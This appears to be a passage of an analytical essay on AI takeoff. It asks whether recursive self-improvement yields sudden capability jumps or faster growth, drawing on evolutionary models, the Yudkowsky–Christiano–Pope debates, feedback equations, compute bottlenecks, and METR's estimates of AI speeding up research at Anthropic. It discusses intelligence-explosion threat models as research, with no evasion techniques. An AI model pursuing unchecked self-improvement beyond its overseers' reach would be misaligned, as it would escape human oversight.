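| Both mutations must occur in the same generation | 2 billion |

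The depth of the valley affects the wait much more than the height of the peak beyond it. A fourfold increase in the final advantage only halves the wait, while a 1% penalty on the intermediate makes it about 45 times as long. Weissman and colleagues also find that wide valleys are less of an obstacle than they seem, if the intermediates are neutral and the population is large enough. Requiring a third mutation, also with odds of one in a million, would make each lineage only about 15 times less likely to succeed, but the formula would then hold only for populations well above 67,000.

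The plateau gives almost no information about when it will end. Successful lineages arise at random at a constant average rate, so even after 400,000 generations without one, the average remaining wait is about 447,000 generations. Among many identical populations, one in ten would succeed within about 47,000 generations, and one in ten would take more than a million. Average fitness alone would not show beforehand which populations would succeed early.

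The mathematics explains why the change is sudden but doesn't predict its size. In the example, the gain is only 5%. The citrate users gained much more because they had reached a large food supply. The model also leaves out competition from other improvements, which Leon and colleagues found was one of the main reasons for the delay in their case.

In the valley-crossing model, ten times as many organisms (the equivalent of variants in an AI search) cut the wait by about a factor of ten, whereas adding variants in Lo and Zhao's model brings diminishing gains. An AI search would benefit even more from a proposer that can make both changes in one edit. If the proposer made both at once only once in a million attempts, the wait in the example would fall from 447,000 generations to 2,000. A language model that sometimes replaces a whole subroutine correctly could make long plateaus much less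 common, and gains would follow one another more closely.

### Human intelligence as a precedent

Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor about six or seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. Their brains have much the same basic structure, though a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chimpanzee's about 28 billion. Yet people have built cities and gone to the Moon, while chimpanzees use sticks and stones as tools.

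In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky treats this contrast as evidence about the returns to improving a mind. He argues that selection on our ancestors didn't have to become vastly stronger, or their brains vastly larger, to produce these results. He concludes that improvements to intelligence don't run into steeply diminishing returns around the human level. If AI is similar, a moderate improvement to a system of limited ability might produce one that far surpasses it. People could also misjudge how close they were to such a gain, because the earlier system's achievements would look unimpressive.

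Whether human evolution made a sudden jump depends on what people measure. Brain size grew over a few million years, not in a single leap from 28 to 86 billion neurons. Technology grew much faster, but mostly long after brains had reached roughly their present size. Human brains have been about as large as they are now for some 300,000 years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. The record is therefore stronger evidence that a moderate biological change eventually had a large effect than that the effect was immediate.

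Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disputes the comparison with chimpanzees in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). For most of the history of apes, a slightly better ability to develop technology would have done little to help them reproduce. He argues that chimpanzees are bad at technology largely because evolution had never selected for it, and that the relevant abilities improved quickly but continuously once it did. He adds that humans outperform chimpanzees by much less on the tasks chimpanzees evolved for.

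On this reading, AI should show fewer surprises of this kind, because developers select for usefulness all the time. If a system had even a little of a valuable ability, they would notice and improve it, so a series of increasingly useful systems would come before a very powerful one. This argument is part of Christiano's broader case for continuous progress.

His reply has two weaknesses. The claim that progress was smooth once selection on our ancestors changed is difficult to test, because we can't easily establish when it changed or how strongly. Developers can also change what they select for. Reasoning models, for example, came from training that rewarded correct answers after long chains of reasoning, and they may have caused the one-off gain in Epoch AI's curves. The field had always wanted better reasoning, as Christiano would expect, but a change in training methods could still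 produce a sudden jump.

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, offers a different explanation in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while its training to behave safely fails to carry over. Pope distinguishes evolution, which slowly adjusts the genes that build a brain, from the extensive learning that the brain does during an animal's life. In most species, nearly all of that learning is lost when the animal dies. Language and culture let humans pass on much more of it, which gave them a second form of inheritance alongside genes.

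A small improvement in such a channel could greatly increase what a population knows. Suppose each generation discovers 100 useful things and passes on a fraction *f* of everything it knows. The total eventually levels off at 100 ÷ (1 − f) things, which is 200 if *f* is 50%, 1,000 at 90%, and 10,000 at 99%. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies the total by ten, even though nobody has become better at discovering things. A modest change in the brain that improved teaching or imitation could have had this effect, and the knowledge would still have taken many generations to accumulate. This would explain both Yudkowsky's observation and the long delay before farming.

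Pope argues that AI can't make the same leap in the same way because it already has the second channel. Training puts what a model learns directly into weights that developers can copy, and its training data contain much of what human culture has accumulated. There is no large store of learning that each generation of AI loses and the next could suddenly start to keep. He still thinks progress could become fast for other reasons, such as AI systems contributing to AI research or choosing useful training data.

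His argument works better for training than for what agents learn afterwards. A language model doesn't normally change its weights while it works, so much of what it learns during a task is lost unless the agent stores it elsewhere. Better ways to keep that experience might have some of the effect that culture had on humans. The notes that the hyperagents left for later rounds are an early example, though the experience they carried to a new task seems mainly to have saved time.

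## Does deliberate self-improvement produce a jump or only faster growth?

Self-improvement has a source of acceleration that blind evolution lacks, because the system that gets better is also the one looking for the next improvement. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on this feedback. A short equation can show how strong the feedback must be for growth to speed up, and what curve the growth follows.

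### A model of the feedback

Let *A* be a system's capability, meaning how quickly it can do AI research. In the simplest model, capability grows at a rate proportional to some power of itself:

dA/dt = k × A^r

The constant *k* sets the overall speed. The exponent *r* combines two opposing effects. A more capable system gets more research done each month, which raises *r*. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work, which lowers *r*.

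Solving the equation for the time needed to go from *A* to 2*A* gives a constant multiplied by A^(1 − r). The next doubling starts from twice the capability, so it takes 2^(1 − r) times as long. There are three cases:

- If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Capability keeps rising, but its percentage growth slows down.
- If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth.
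- If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. The times add up to a finite total, so the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. That total is the first doubling time divided by 1 − 2^(1 − r).

The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) take | Reaches infinity after |
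|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 42 months | 242 months | Never |
| 1 | The same | 12 months | 120 months | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 3.4 months | 70 months | 93 months |
| 2 | Half as long | 17 hours | Just under 24 months | 24 months |

No real quantity becomes infinite. Before that date, something the equation leaves out, such as the supply of chips, would start to limit growth.

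Growth is smooth even in the explosive case. With *r* at 2, capability after *t* months is 24 ÷ (24 − t) times its starting level, so it doubles from 12 to 24 times that level between months 22 and 23. Daily readings would show a rise of about 1.7% on the first day of that month and slightly more on each day after, but monthly readings would make the doubling look like a jump.

### Where a step could come from

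A jump therefore needs something the equation leaves out, and Yudkowsky has suggested two candidates. One is a threshold below which self-improvement fails. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. As long as each neutron led to fewer than one new neutron on average, every reaction died away. When the average reached 1.0006, the reaction's intensity doubled about every two minutes.

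If each improvement a system makes leads to *c* further improvements of the same size, one initial improvement produces a total of 1 ÷ (1 − *c*) improvements, counting the first. That total is 2 if *c* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. If *c* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. When *c* is close to 1, a slightly better system could therefore end up improving far more.

The Self-Taught Optimizer may have encountered a threshold of this kind, since it got worse over successive rounds with GPT-3.5 but improved with GPT-4. But no scaffold-rewriting system has yet shown runaway improvement after passing that point. AIDE²'s successful rewrites, for instance, didn't become more frequent.

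Crossing a threshold also changes the rate of growth before it changes the level. When Fermi's reactor crossed its threshold, the reaction began to grow instead of dying away, and he could follow the rise on his instruments throughout. Self-improvement would amount to a jump in practice only if its loop ran much faster than people checked on it. An agent that rewrites its scaffold can finish a round in hours, while a laboratory that trains a new model needs months.

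Yudkowsky's other candidate is a single insight worth many small ones. If only a few deep ideas separate today's systems from a much better design, finding one could raise capability all at once. Hanson thinks such ideas are rare. He argues that most progress comes from many small innovations that spread between people and firms, so a project improving itself in isolation would be competing with everyone else's combined progress. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?* (2018), he adds that the most-cited papers receive a similar share of citations in every academic field, which suggests that AI doesn't depend on breakthroughs more than other fields do.

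AI Impacts' historical survey mostly supports Hanson, since large, robust discontinuities accounted for only a small share of progress. But that share came from just ten events, so a single breakthrough can matter a great deal.

Christiano makes a different argument for continuity in *Takeoff Speeds*. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, he expects someone to build a slightly worse one, which will already have had large effects. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Such a takeoff could still be explosive, since output following the *r* = 2 curve would double in four years, then in two, then in one. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether there will be useful intermediate systems.

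A new technology often starts out worse than the old one but improves faster. When it overtakes the old one, the best available performance starts growing faster but doesn't jump. The usual reply is that people invest little in a technology while it is worse, which leaves many easy improvements for whoever first invests seriously in it. Growth could then speed up very sharply and surprise people who had been watching only the old technology.

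Reasoning models are a recent test of both views. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two predicted unseen text about equally well, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general capability index and o3 scored 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This looks like one insight worth many small ones. But OpenAI released o1-preview and o1 between those two models, so slightly worse versions came first, as Christiano would expect.

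### How strong is the feedback?

There is little good data on whether *r* exceeds 1 for AI research. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask how many times AI software doubles in efficiency or ability when the total research effort behind it doubles. If AI does the research, growth accelerates when this number, *m*, is above 1. Eth and Davidson conclude that the feedback could plausibly overcome diminishing returns. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden use a central estimate of 1.2 for *m*, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

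The literature often calls this number *r* too, but it differs from the exponent in the feedback equation. If software equals total past research raised to the power *m*, and the software does all the new research, then r = 2 − 1/m. With a first doubling of 12 months, the central estimate gives an *r* of 1.17, and software reaches infinity after about 110 months. The top of the range gives 1.72 and about 30 months. At the bottom, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last, so growth soon nearly stops. The range therefore includes everything from a brief spurt to an explosion.

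The history of other software provides some evidence. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated *m* at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. Such estimates are fragile because nobody recorded research effort directly, and a field's past may not predict what happens once AI does the research.

Davidson and Houlden also considered how far software could improve before reaching its limits, and estimated about a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would produce more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. Ten years of progress in one would put the field nine years ahead of its old trend by AI Impacts' formula, just short of a moderate discontinuity, although progress in Davidson and Houlden's model follows a smooth curve.

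### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion assume far more growth than they have justified. They usually have in mind a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and ordinary exponential growth may take too long to produce one. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Many defenders therefore assume growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 version, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, passes a thousandfold increase a few days before month 18, and reaches infinity at month 18. Those figures correspond to an *r* of about 1.8 in the feedback equation.

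People have been wrong before when they extrapolated curves like this. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and Thorstad cites a projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He asks for evidence that rapid growth in AI would last through many orders of magnitude, not just that it has begun.

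He doubts that it would last mainly because good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Chip makers doubled hardware capacity every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold, so they had to keep putting in more people and money.

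The chip figures also support a reply to Thorstad. Over forty-three years, capacity doubled about 21 times, while an eighteenfold increase in research effort amounts to about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore yielded roughly five doublings of capacity, which would make *m* about 5. If chips had done the research themselves, and had become better researchers in proportion to their capacity, progress would have accelerated despite the falling productivity. The second condition is hard to meet, because doubling a computer's speed doesn't double the number of good ideas it produces. Still, diminishing returns rule out an explosion only if they are strong enough to outweigh the growth in the research workforce.

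A self-improvement loop could also be dangerous with far less growth than Thorstad is arguing against. If it produced five years of progress in one year and then levelled off, people would have little time to prepare. His objection to sustained growth over many orders of magnitude is harder to answer, because neither the history of other software nor a year or two of fast progress in AI can show what happens that far ahead.

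### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

AI research takes experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. A laboratory can run ten times as many automated researchers much sooner than it can build ten times as many data centres. If computing power is a bottleneck, the extra researchers will mostly wait for results.

Economists describe this problem with a formula for how well one input can replace another. Suppose labour and computing power matter equally, and a laboratory multiplies its research labour by *L* without adding computing power beyond what it had already planned. Research then speeds up by a factor of:

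[½ + ½ × L^p]^(1/p)

Here *p* is zero or negative, and more negative values mean that labour is a poorer substitute for computing power. As *p* approaches zero, the formula becomes the square root of *L*.

| p | Labour needed for research to go 2.5 times as fast | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 times as much | No limit |
| −0.2 | 7.7 times as much | 32 times |
| −0.4 | 10.8 times as much | 5.7 times |
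| −1 | No amount is enough | 2 times |

Small differences in *p* therefore determine whether the loop can run far or stalls almost at once. Even when *p* is zero and there is no ceiling, the square root weakens the feedback. With a fixed stock of chips, growth would accelerate only if *m* were above 2 when measured with labour and computing power growing together.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four leading AI laboratories for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. With their basic model, they estimated that labour can replace computing power fairly easily. They found the opposite when they accounted for the growing amount of computing power needed for experiments on the largest models. The data don't settle the question, because they cover so few laboratories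 and the two estimates differ so much.

Davidson doubts that computing power for experiments is a severe bottleneck. As models have grown, laboratories have been able to run fewer full-scale experiments with the same computing power, yet algorithms have kept improving. Better researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, stop failures early and learn more from small models. The sceptics' best answer is that some discoveries work only at large scale, so small experiments can mislead. Chen and colleagues list computing power among the constraints that still limit open-ended self-improvement, along with the need for reliable outside feedback and the tendency of models to get worse when they train on their own output.

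### Task length

The length of tasks that models can complete has grown fast and fairly steadily, according to METR. In its first analysis, in March 2025, METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best models at that time had a 50% chance of completing a task of about an hour. The doubling time is now about 3.6 months, though Kinniment and colleagues note that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

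That change is a bend in the trend. An *r* above 1 would make the doubling time fall by half, but one improvement in training methods could do the same. Epoch AI found that the acceleration in several measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. AI agents were then too weak to contribute much to AI research, so the original bend probably didn't come from self-improvement. Epoch AI also cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

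The same proportional increase in time horizon is easier to achieve at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are nearly as easy for AI as tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model could appear to jump as its time horizon moved through the 2-to-30-minute range. But the best models were already past that range by March 2025, so this effect can't explain the rapid growth since then.

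Errors in the times recorded for humans to complete tasks affect the trend less than they affect any one model's score. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in those times could raise or lower the scores by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

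### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The record that Cotra and Denain analysed bends much more sharply. On their fitted lines, the loss of OpenAI's base models, which measures how badly they predict unseen text, fell by a little under 0.09 in the nearly four years before February 2026 and by about 0.12 in the nine months after. METR estimates that the decline became four to ten times as fast, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

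The contrast is partly due to slow progress before the bend. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's base models barely improved on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining.

This makes a rival explanation plausible. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, along with computing power that had become available in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around the time of the bend as the result of two years of research. gw doesn't claim to have proved this explanation, but thinks any other should have to beat it. If gw is right, much of the fall in loss is a delayed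 catch-up, which AI Impacts' method doesn't count as a discontinuity.

Techkoll reports that two broader measures, the capability indexes from Epoch AI and METR, also show no break at that point. Three METR researchers tentatively suggest that models differ in how well they use long answers to reason, and that this ability can raise benchmark scores without much change in loss. GPT-4o and o3 are an example.

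Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December, also fell faster in 2026, though METR judged the change less clear. Anthropic's earlier models had kept improving on this measure while OpenAI's had stalled. The two companies tested their models on different text, so nobody can compare the curves directly. The loss data show a strong bend at OpenAI and a weaker one at Anthropic, but they don't show a jump in general capability and can't establish that AI caused either bend.

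### The pace of research at Anthropic

In November, METR examined more directly whether AI is speeding up its own development at Anthropic. Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the evaluators wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

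The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

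METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the evaluators are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the increase is about 0.7, so AI help alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because it rests on redacted evidence. Anthropic said the redactions keep out confidential information that could help other developers.

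Whether the index shows a jump or faster growth depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, but he thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Mythos belonged to a new, larger family of models, so size would explain at least part of a jump there. The data include few models, but faster growth seems well supported, and an additional jump is possible.

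The cause of the bend is more doubtful. In a late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2024) argues against self-improvement as the cause. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company's progress sped up once, and progress in the best models overall hasn't sped up twice. Anthropic may therefore have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. This explanation fits METR's lower figure for all developers and its view that non-AI factors helped start the acceleration, but it conflicts with METR's judgement about what sustains the faster pace now.

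If METR is right about the cause, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why:

1. Capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
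2. Better algorithms take both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and *p* is zero, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, it may need to be about 10 times.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. This is close to Cotra's figure but supports it only weakly, because people often misjudge how much AI helps them. Her argument is also relevant to the compute bottleneck, because if AI labour really has made algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, *p* can't be as low as −1, at least when labour and computing power matter equally.

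Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious about models from July, calling it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra writes that superintelligence could arrive within a year on a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds.

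Her third step is a reason to doubt that extrapolation, because even keeping up the present pace takes more and more help from AI. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

Later models should help to separate the explanations. If Anthropic's gain came from a late improvement in its training methods, its scores should keep rising along the new, steeper line. If AI labour is feeding back on itself, their growth should keep accelerating. With an *r* of 1.2, though, the growth rate doubles only after capability has increased 32-fold, so a year of noisy scores might look much the same under either explanation.

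## Which route is likelier to produce a discontinuity?

Bacteria and AI laboratories differ in too many ways for their records to show which route is more prone to jumps. A mathematical model can remove these differences. In Lo and Zhao's model, populations face the same change in their environment and differ only in how they adapt.

### One change, three ways to adapt

Every individual in the model chooses between two actions. In each generation, chance determines which action works for the whole population, and only individuals that chose it have offspring. Suppose the first action works 60% of the time. A lineage whose members all choose the first action dies out the first time that action fails. Lo and Zhao prove that a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 60% of its members choose the first action and 40% the second.

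Any other split costs the lineage some growth, a loss that Lo and Zhao call growth regret. If the first action works with probability *p* and a fraction *f* of the lineage chooses it:

growth regret = p × ln(p ÷ f) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − f)]

A lineage at 40% when 60% would be best has a regret of 0.081, so it typically grows about 8% less per generation than it could. Near the best split, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap cuts regret to about a quarter.

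In the worked case, the best split suddenly changes from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new way, and so do all its descendants. The other lineage starts at 40%, and its fate depends on the mechanism:

- Under Darwinian evolution, it keeps its old behaviour. The population adapts only because the better-suited lineage outgrows it.
- Under Lamarckian evolution, it also learns, and its offspring inherit what it learned. Each generation closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap, here 10%.
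- Under agent-directed evolution, it first generates *n* variants of itself, and an evaluator picks the best one for further learning. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to a maximum ρ, here 50%.

The adaptation rate measures how fast regret shrinks in the long run.

| Mechanism | Adaptation rate | In the worked case | Regret removed per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 2Δ | 0.162 | 15% |
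| Lamarckian | −2 ln(1 − λ) | 0.211 | 19% |
| Agent-directed | −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2G | 0.824 | 56% |

Δ is the regret of the old behaviour, 0.081. *G* is the average of −ln(1 − ρU), where *U* is the largest of *n* random numbers between 0 and 1. The worked case uses one variant per generation.

Agent-directed evolution always has a higher rate than Lamarckian evolution, because *G* is positive. Lamarckian evolution has a higher rate than Darwinian evolution only if the share of the gap that learning closes each generation (λ) is greater than the share of growth lost to the old behaviour (1 − e^(−Δ), or 7.8% here).

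Lo and Zhao ran 200,000 simulations of this case. The next table shows the average number of generations it took for regret to fall to a given share of its original value.

| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 |

Darwinian evolution is so slow mainly because the better-suited lineage starts out rare and has to multiply before it affects the average. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty. If that lineage started ten times rarer, adaptation would take about 28 generations longer (ln 10 ÷ 0.081). Selection could never create the lineage if it didn't already exist. The other two mechanisms avoid the delay because the common lineage improves itself.

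### Why the slowest route looks most like a jump

Lo and Zhao study speed, not jumps, but the shape of each route's curve can be inferred from their figures. If regret fell by the same percentage every generation, removing the first 90% would take as long as then bringing it down to 1%. The Lamarckian route fits that pattern, at 11 generations for each step, and the agent-directed route comes close, at 3.4 and then 2.8. Darwinian selection alone takes 125 generations for the first step and only 20 for the second, so its curve is a plateau followed by a steep drop.

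According to the model's equations, the plateau on an average path lasts about 75 generations, during which more than 90% of the regret remains. The regret then falls from 90% to 10% in about 45 generations, which makes the slowest of the three routes the most step-like.

Agent-directed evolution takes larger single steps than selection. It typically removes 56% of the remaining regret in a generation, while selection never removes more than about 12% of the original regret in one step. But a discontinuity is a departure from the earlier pace, and large steps are normal for agent-directed evolution, so their size alone doesn't make them discontinuities. The comparison also depends on how long a generation lasts, because the model measures time in generations rather than hours.

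Observers could anticipate the Darwinian drop if they instead measured the size of the better-suited lineage relative to the other one. This ratio grows by an average of about 8% per generation from the start. Similarly, in the citrate experiment, rare cells had the new ability months before the flask turned cloudy.

The model leaves out mutation and local optima, both of which matter for jumps. Without mutation, the better behaviour exists from the beginning and only has to spread. In the valley-crossing model, most of the wait came from producing the right combination of mutations, so real blind searches may have much longer plateaus than this model shows. Behaviour also has only one dimension, so there are no local optima to get stuck in.

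Another simplification favours the agent-directed route. The model assumes that every variant moves in the right direction, whereas real agents, such as Gödel Agent, sometimes make themselves worse. The model also keeps the agent's skill at finding improvements fixed, which excludes the feedback that might produce an intelligence explosion. Lo and Zhao suggest studying such feedback in future research.

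The size of the jump depends on ρ, the maximum share of the gap that one variant can close. When ρ is 50%, even a perfect variant followed by learning removes only about 80% of the regret. If ρ were 100% and the agent tried ten variants, the first generation would remove about 99% on average. Agent-directed evolution can therefore produce a jump when a single edit can reach almost the best possible design. Such edits are probably rare, because real designs have many interacting parts.

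### A search that reaches further as it succeeds

*An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model* (niplav, 2020), a simulation by a pseudonymous blogger, adds two of the missing features, local optima and an improver that gets better. It represents possible AI algorithms as points on a grid, each with a value for how well that algorithm can search for others. A program designed to draw artificial mountains sets the values, so neighbouring points tend to have similar values.

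The AI starts at a random point and repeats the same process 2,048 times:

1. Its resources grow by 0.1%, and its intelligence becomes the value of its current point multiplied by those resources.
2. It compares the adjacent points with its own and moves to the best.
3. It examines every point in a box around itself and becomes the best algorithm it finds there. The number of points in the box grows with the square of its intelligence.

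On a one-dimensional grid, an AI with an intelligence of 10 can examine 100 points on either side, and one with an intelligence of 20 can examine 400. While the AI sits on a local peak, its growing resources slowly widen this range. When the range includes a higher peak, the AI moves there and its intelligence jumps. This widens the range again, which may bring an even higher peak within reach.

Jumps after the first step occurred in all nine runs on grids with more than a million points and in none of the five runs on smaller grids. The small grids didn't show gradual progress, though. In the one run for which niplav prints the readings, intelligence rose from 11 to 246 within the first four and then rose slowly with resources, so the AI seems to have found the highest point almost immediately. On a larger grid with four dimensions, the AI's second jump made it about 16 times as intelligent,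 whereas growth in resources alone would have multiplied intelligence by less than eight over a whole run.

niplav suspects that jumps come later and are larger in bigger spaces. The evidence for this is thin, because each grid had only one run, and the grid with the most dimensions had two fairly early jumps of medium size. The post gives its own confidence level as "highly unlikely".

Two assumptions probably affect the results in opposite directions. Searching a large box takes no longer than searching a small one, which makes jumps easier. But niplav points out that the artificial mountains are too smooth, because most real algorithms would be useless and a few would be far better than the rest. On rougher mountains, an AI might wait longer for a larger jump.

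The simulation combines the two routes. The AI replaces itself with each better algorithm it finds, but it finds them by trying every point within reach and doesn't understand why any of them work. Its jumps require only a distant peak and a search that gradually extends further. If the AI could predict where the peaks were, it would reach the next one sooner, but the jump would be just as large unless there were useful designs in between.

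### When a slow search finds a faster improver

Slow search could also produce a sudden change by finding a much faster way to improve. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, two observers argue about early humans. The sceptic points out that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without designing complex machines, and expects natural selection to remain the better designer for a very long time. The believer replies that brains can learn about designs they haven't tried, and can therefore skip most of the search. Past trends would have supported the sceptic's prediction. Yudkowsky acknowledged in the comments that the analogy doesn't prove anything about AI. It shows that such a switch is possible, but not how likely it is.

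A switch of this kind changes the rate of progress, but the level doesn't have to jump. If the new improver works *k* times as fast as the old one, its lead over the old trend is:

lead in years = (k − 1) × years since the switch

If *k* is 2, the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, progress is one year ahead after a year, which is a visible bend in the trend. If *k* is 100,000, progress is more than 270 years ahead after a day, which would look like a jump to anyone who checked less than once a day.

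The figure of 100,000 comes from Quintin Pope's estimate for human culture in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He assumes that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one update per generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters their culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

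Such a large ratio at the moment of the switch needs explaining. If Christiano is right that slightly worse versions come first, people will switch when *k* is just above 1. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of their late-2021 debate, quotes Yudkowsky's reply that the worse versions might come only a month, or even an hour, earlier.

*k* can be large from the start only if something previously blocked the faster process. In evolution, the obstacle was that each animal's learning was lost when it died. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* calls this unused potential slack. On that account, a slow search produces a sudden change when it removes an obstacle that blocked the use of a large amount of slack.

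Pope thinks AI development has little slack of this kind, because laboratories put most of their training compute into a few large models. He doubts that OpenAI used more computation in total to tune GPT-4's design and training than it used in the final training run. Some experimental methods do have an outer process that adjusts an inner learner, as evolution adjusted brains. One used 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner process as in the outer one, compared with about a billion times as much in evolution. Later work achieved about the same performance with almost none of that inner computation.

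This is a good argument against a repeat of the human case, but it is weaker against smaller switches, such as a better way for agents to keep what they learn during tasks. Pope himself thinks there could be a "sharp upwards kink" in progress around the time AI contributes more to AI research than people do. But he expects any such change to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and easier to test in advance.

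A faster improver may not replace the slow search entirely. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* argues that fast inner methods can be biased in arbitrary ways, so a slow outer process that selects on real results remains useful as a constraint. A laboratory that relied on such a check could use only part of a new improver's speed.

### A step or a bend

Open-ended search is more likely to produce a sudden jump in capability, while directed self-modification is more likely to produce a change in the rate of progress. The best argument for a jump comes from Christiano's case for gradual progress. The summary of his debate with Yudkowsky quotes him as saying that evolution changes continuously on what it selects for but "can change extremely rapidly on other metrics". An open-ended search doesn't select for one fixed measure, so almost any ability people care about may be one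 of those other metrics. The search could accumulate the parts of an ability for a long time before anyone tested for the whole.

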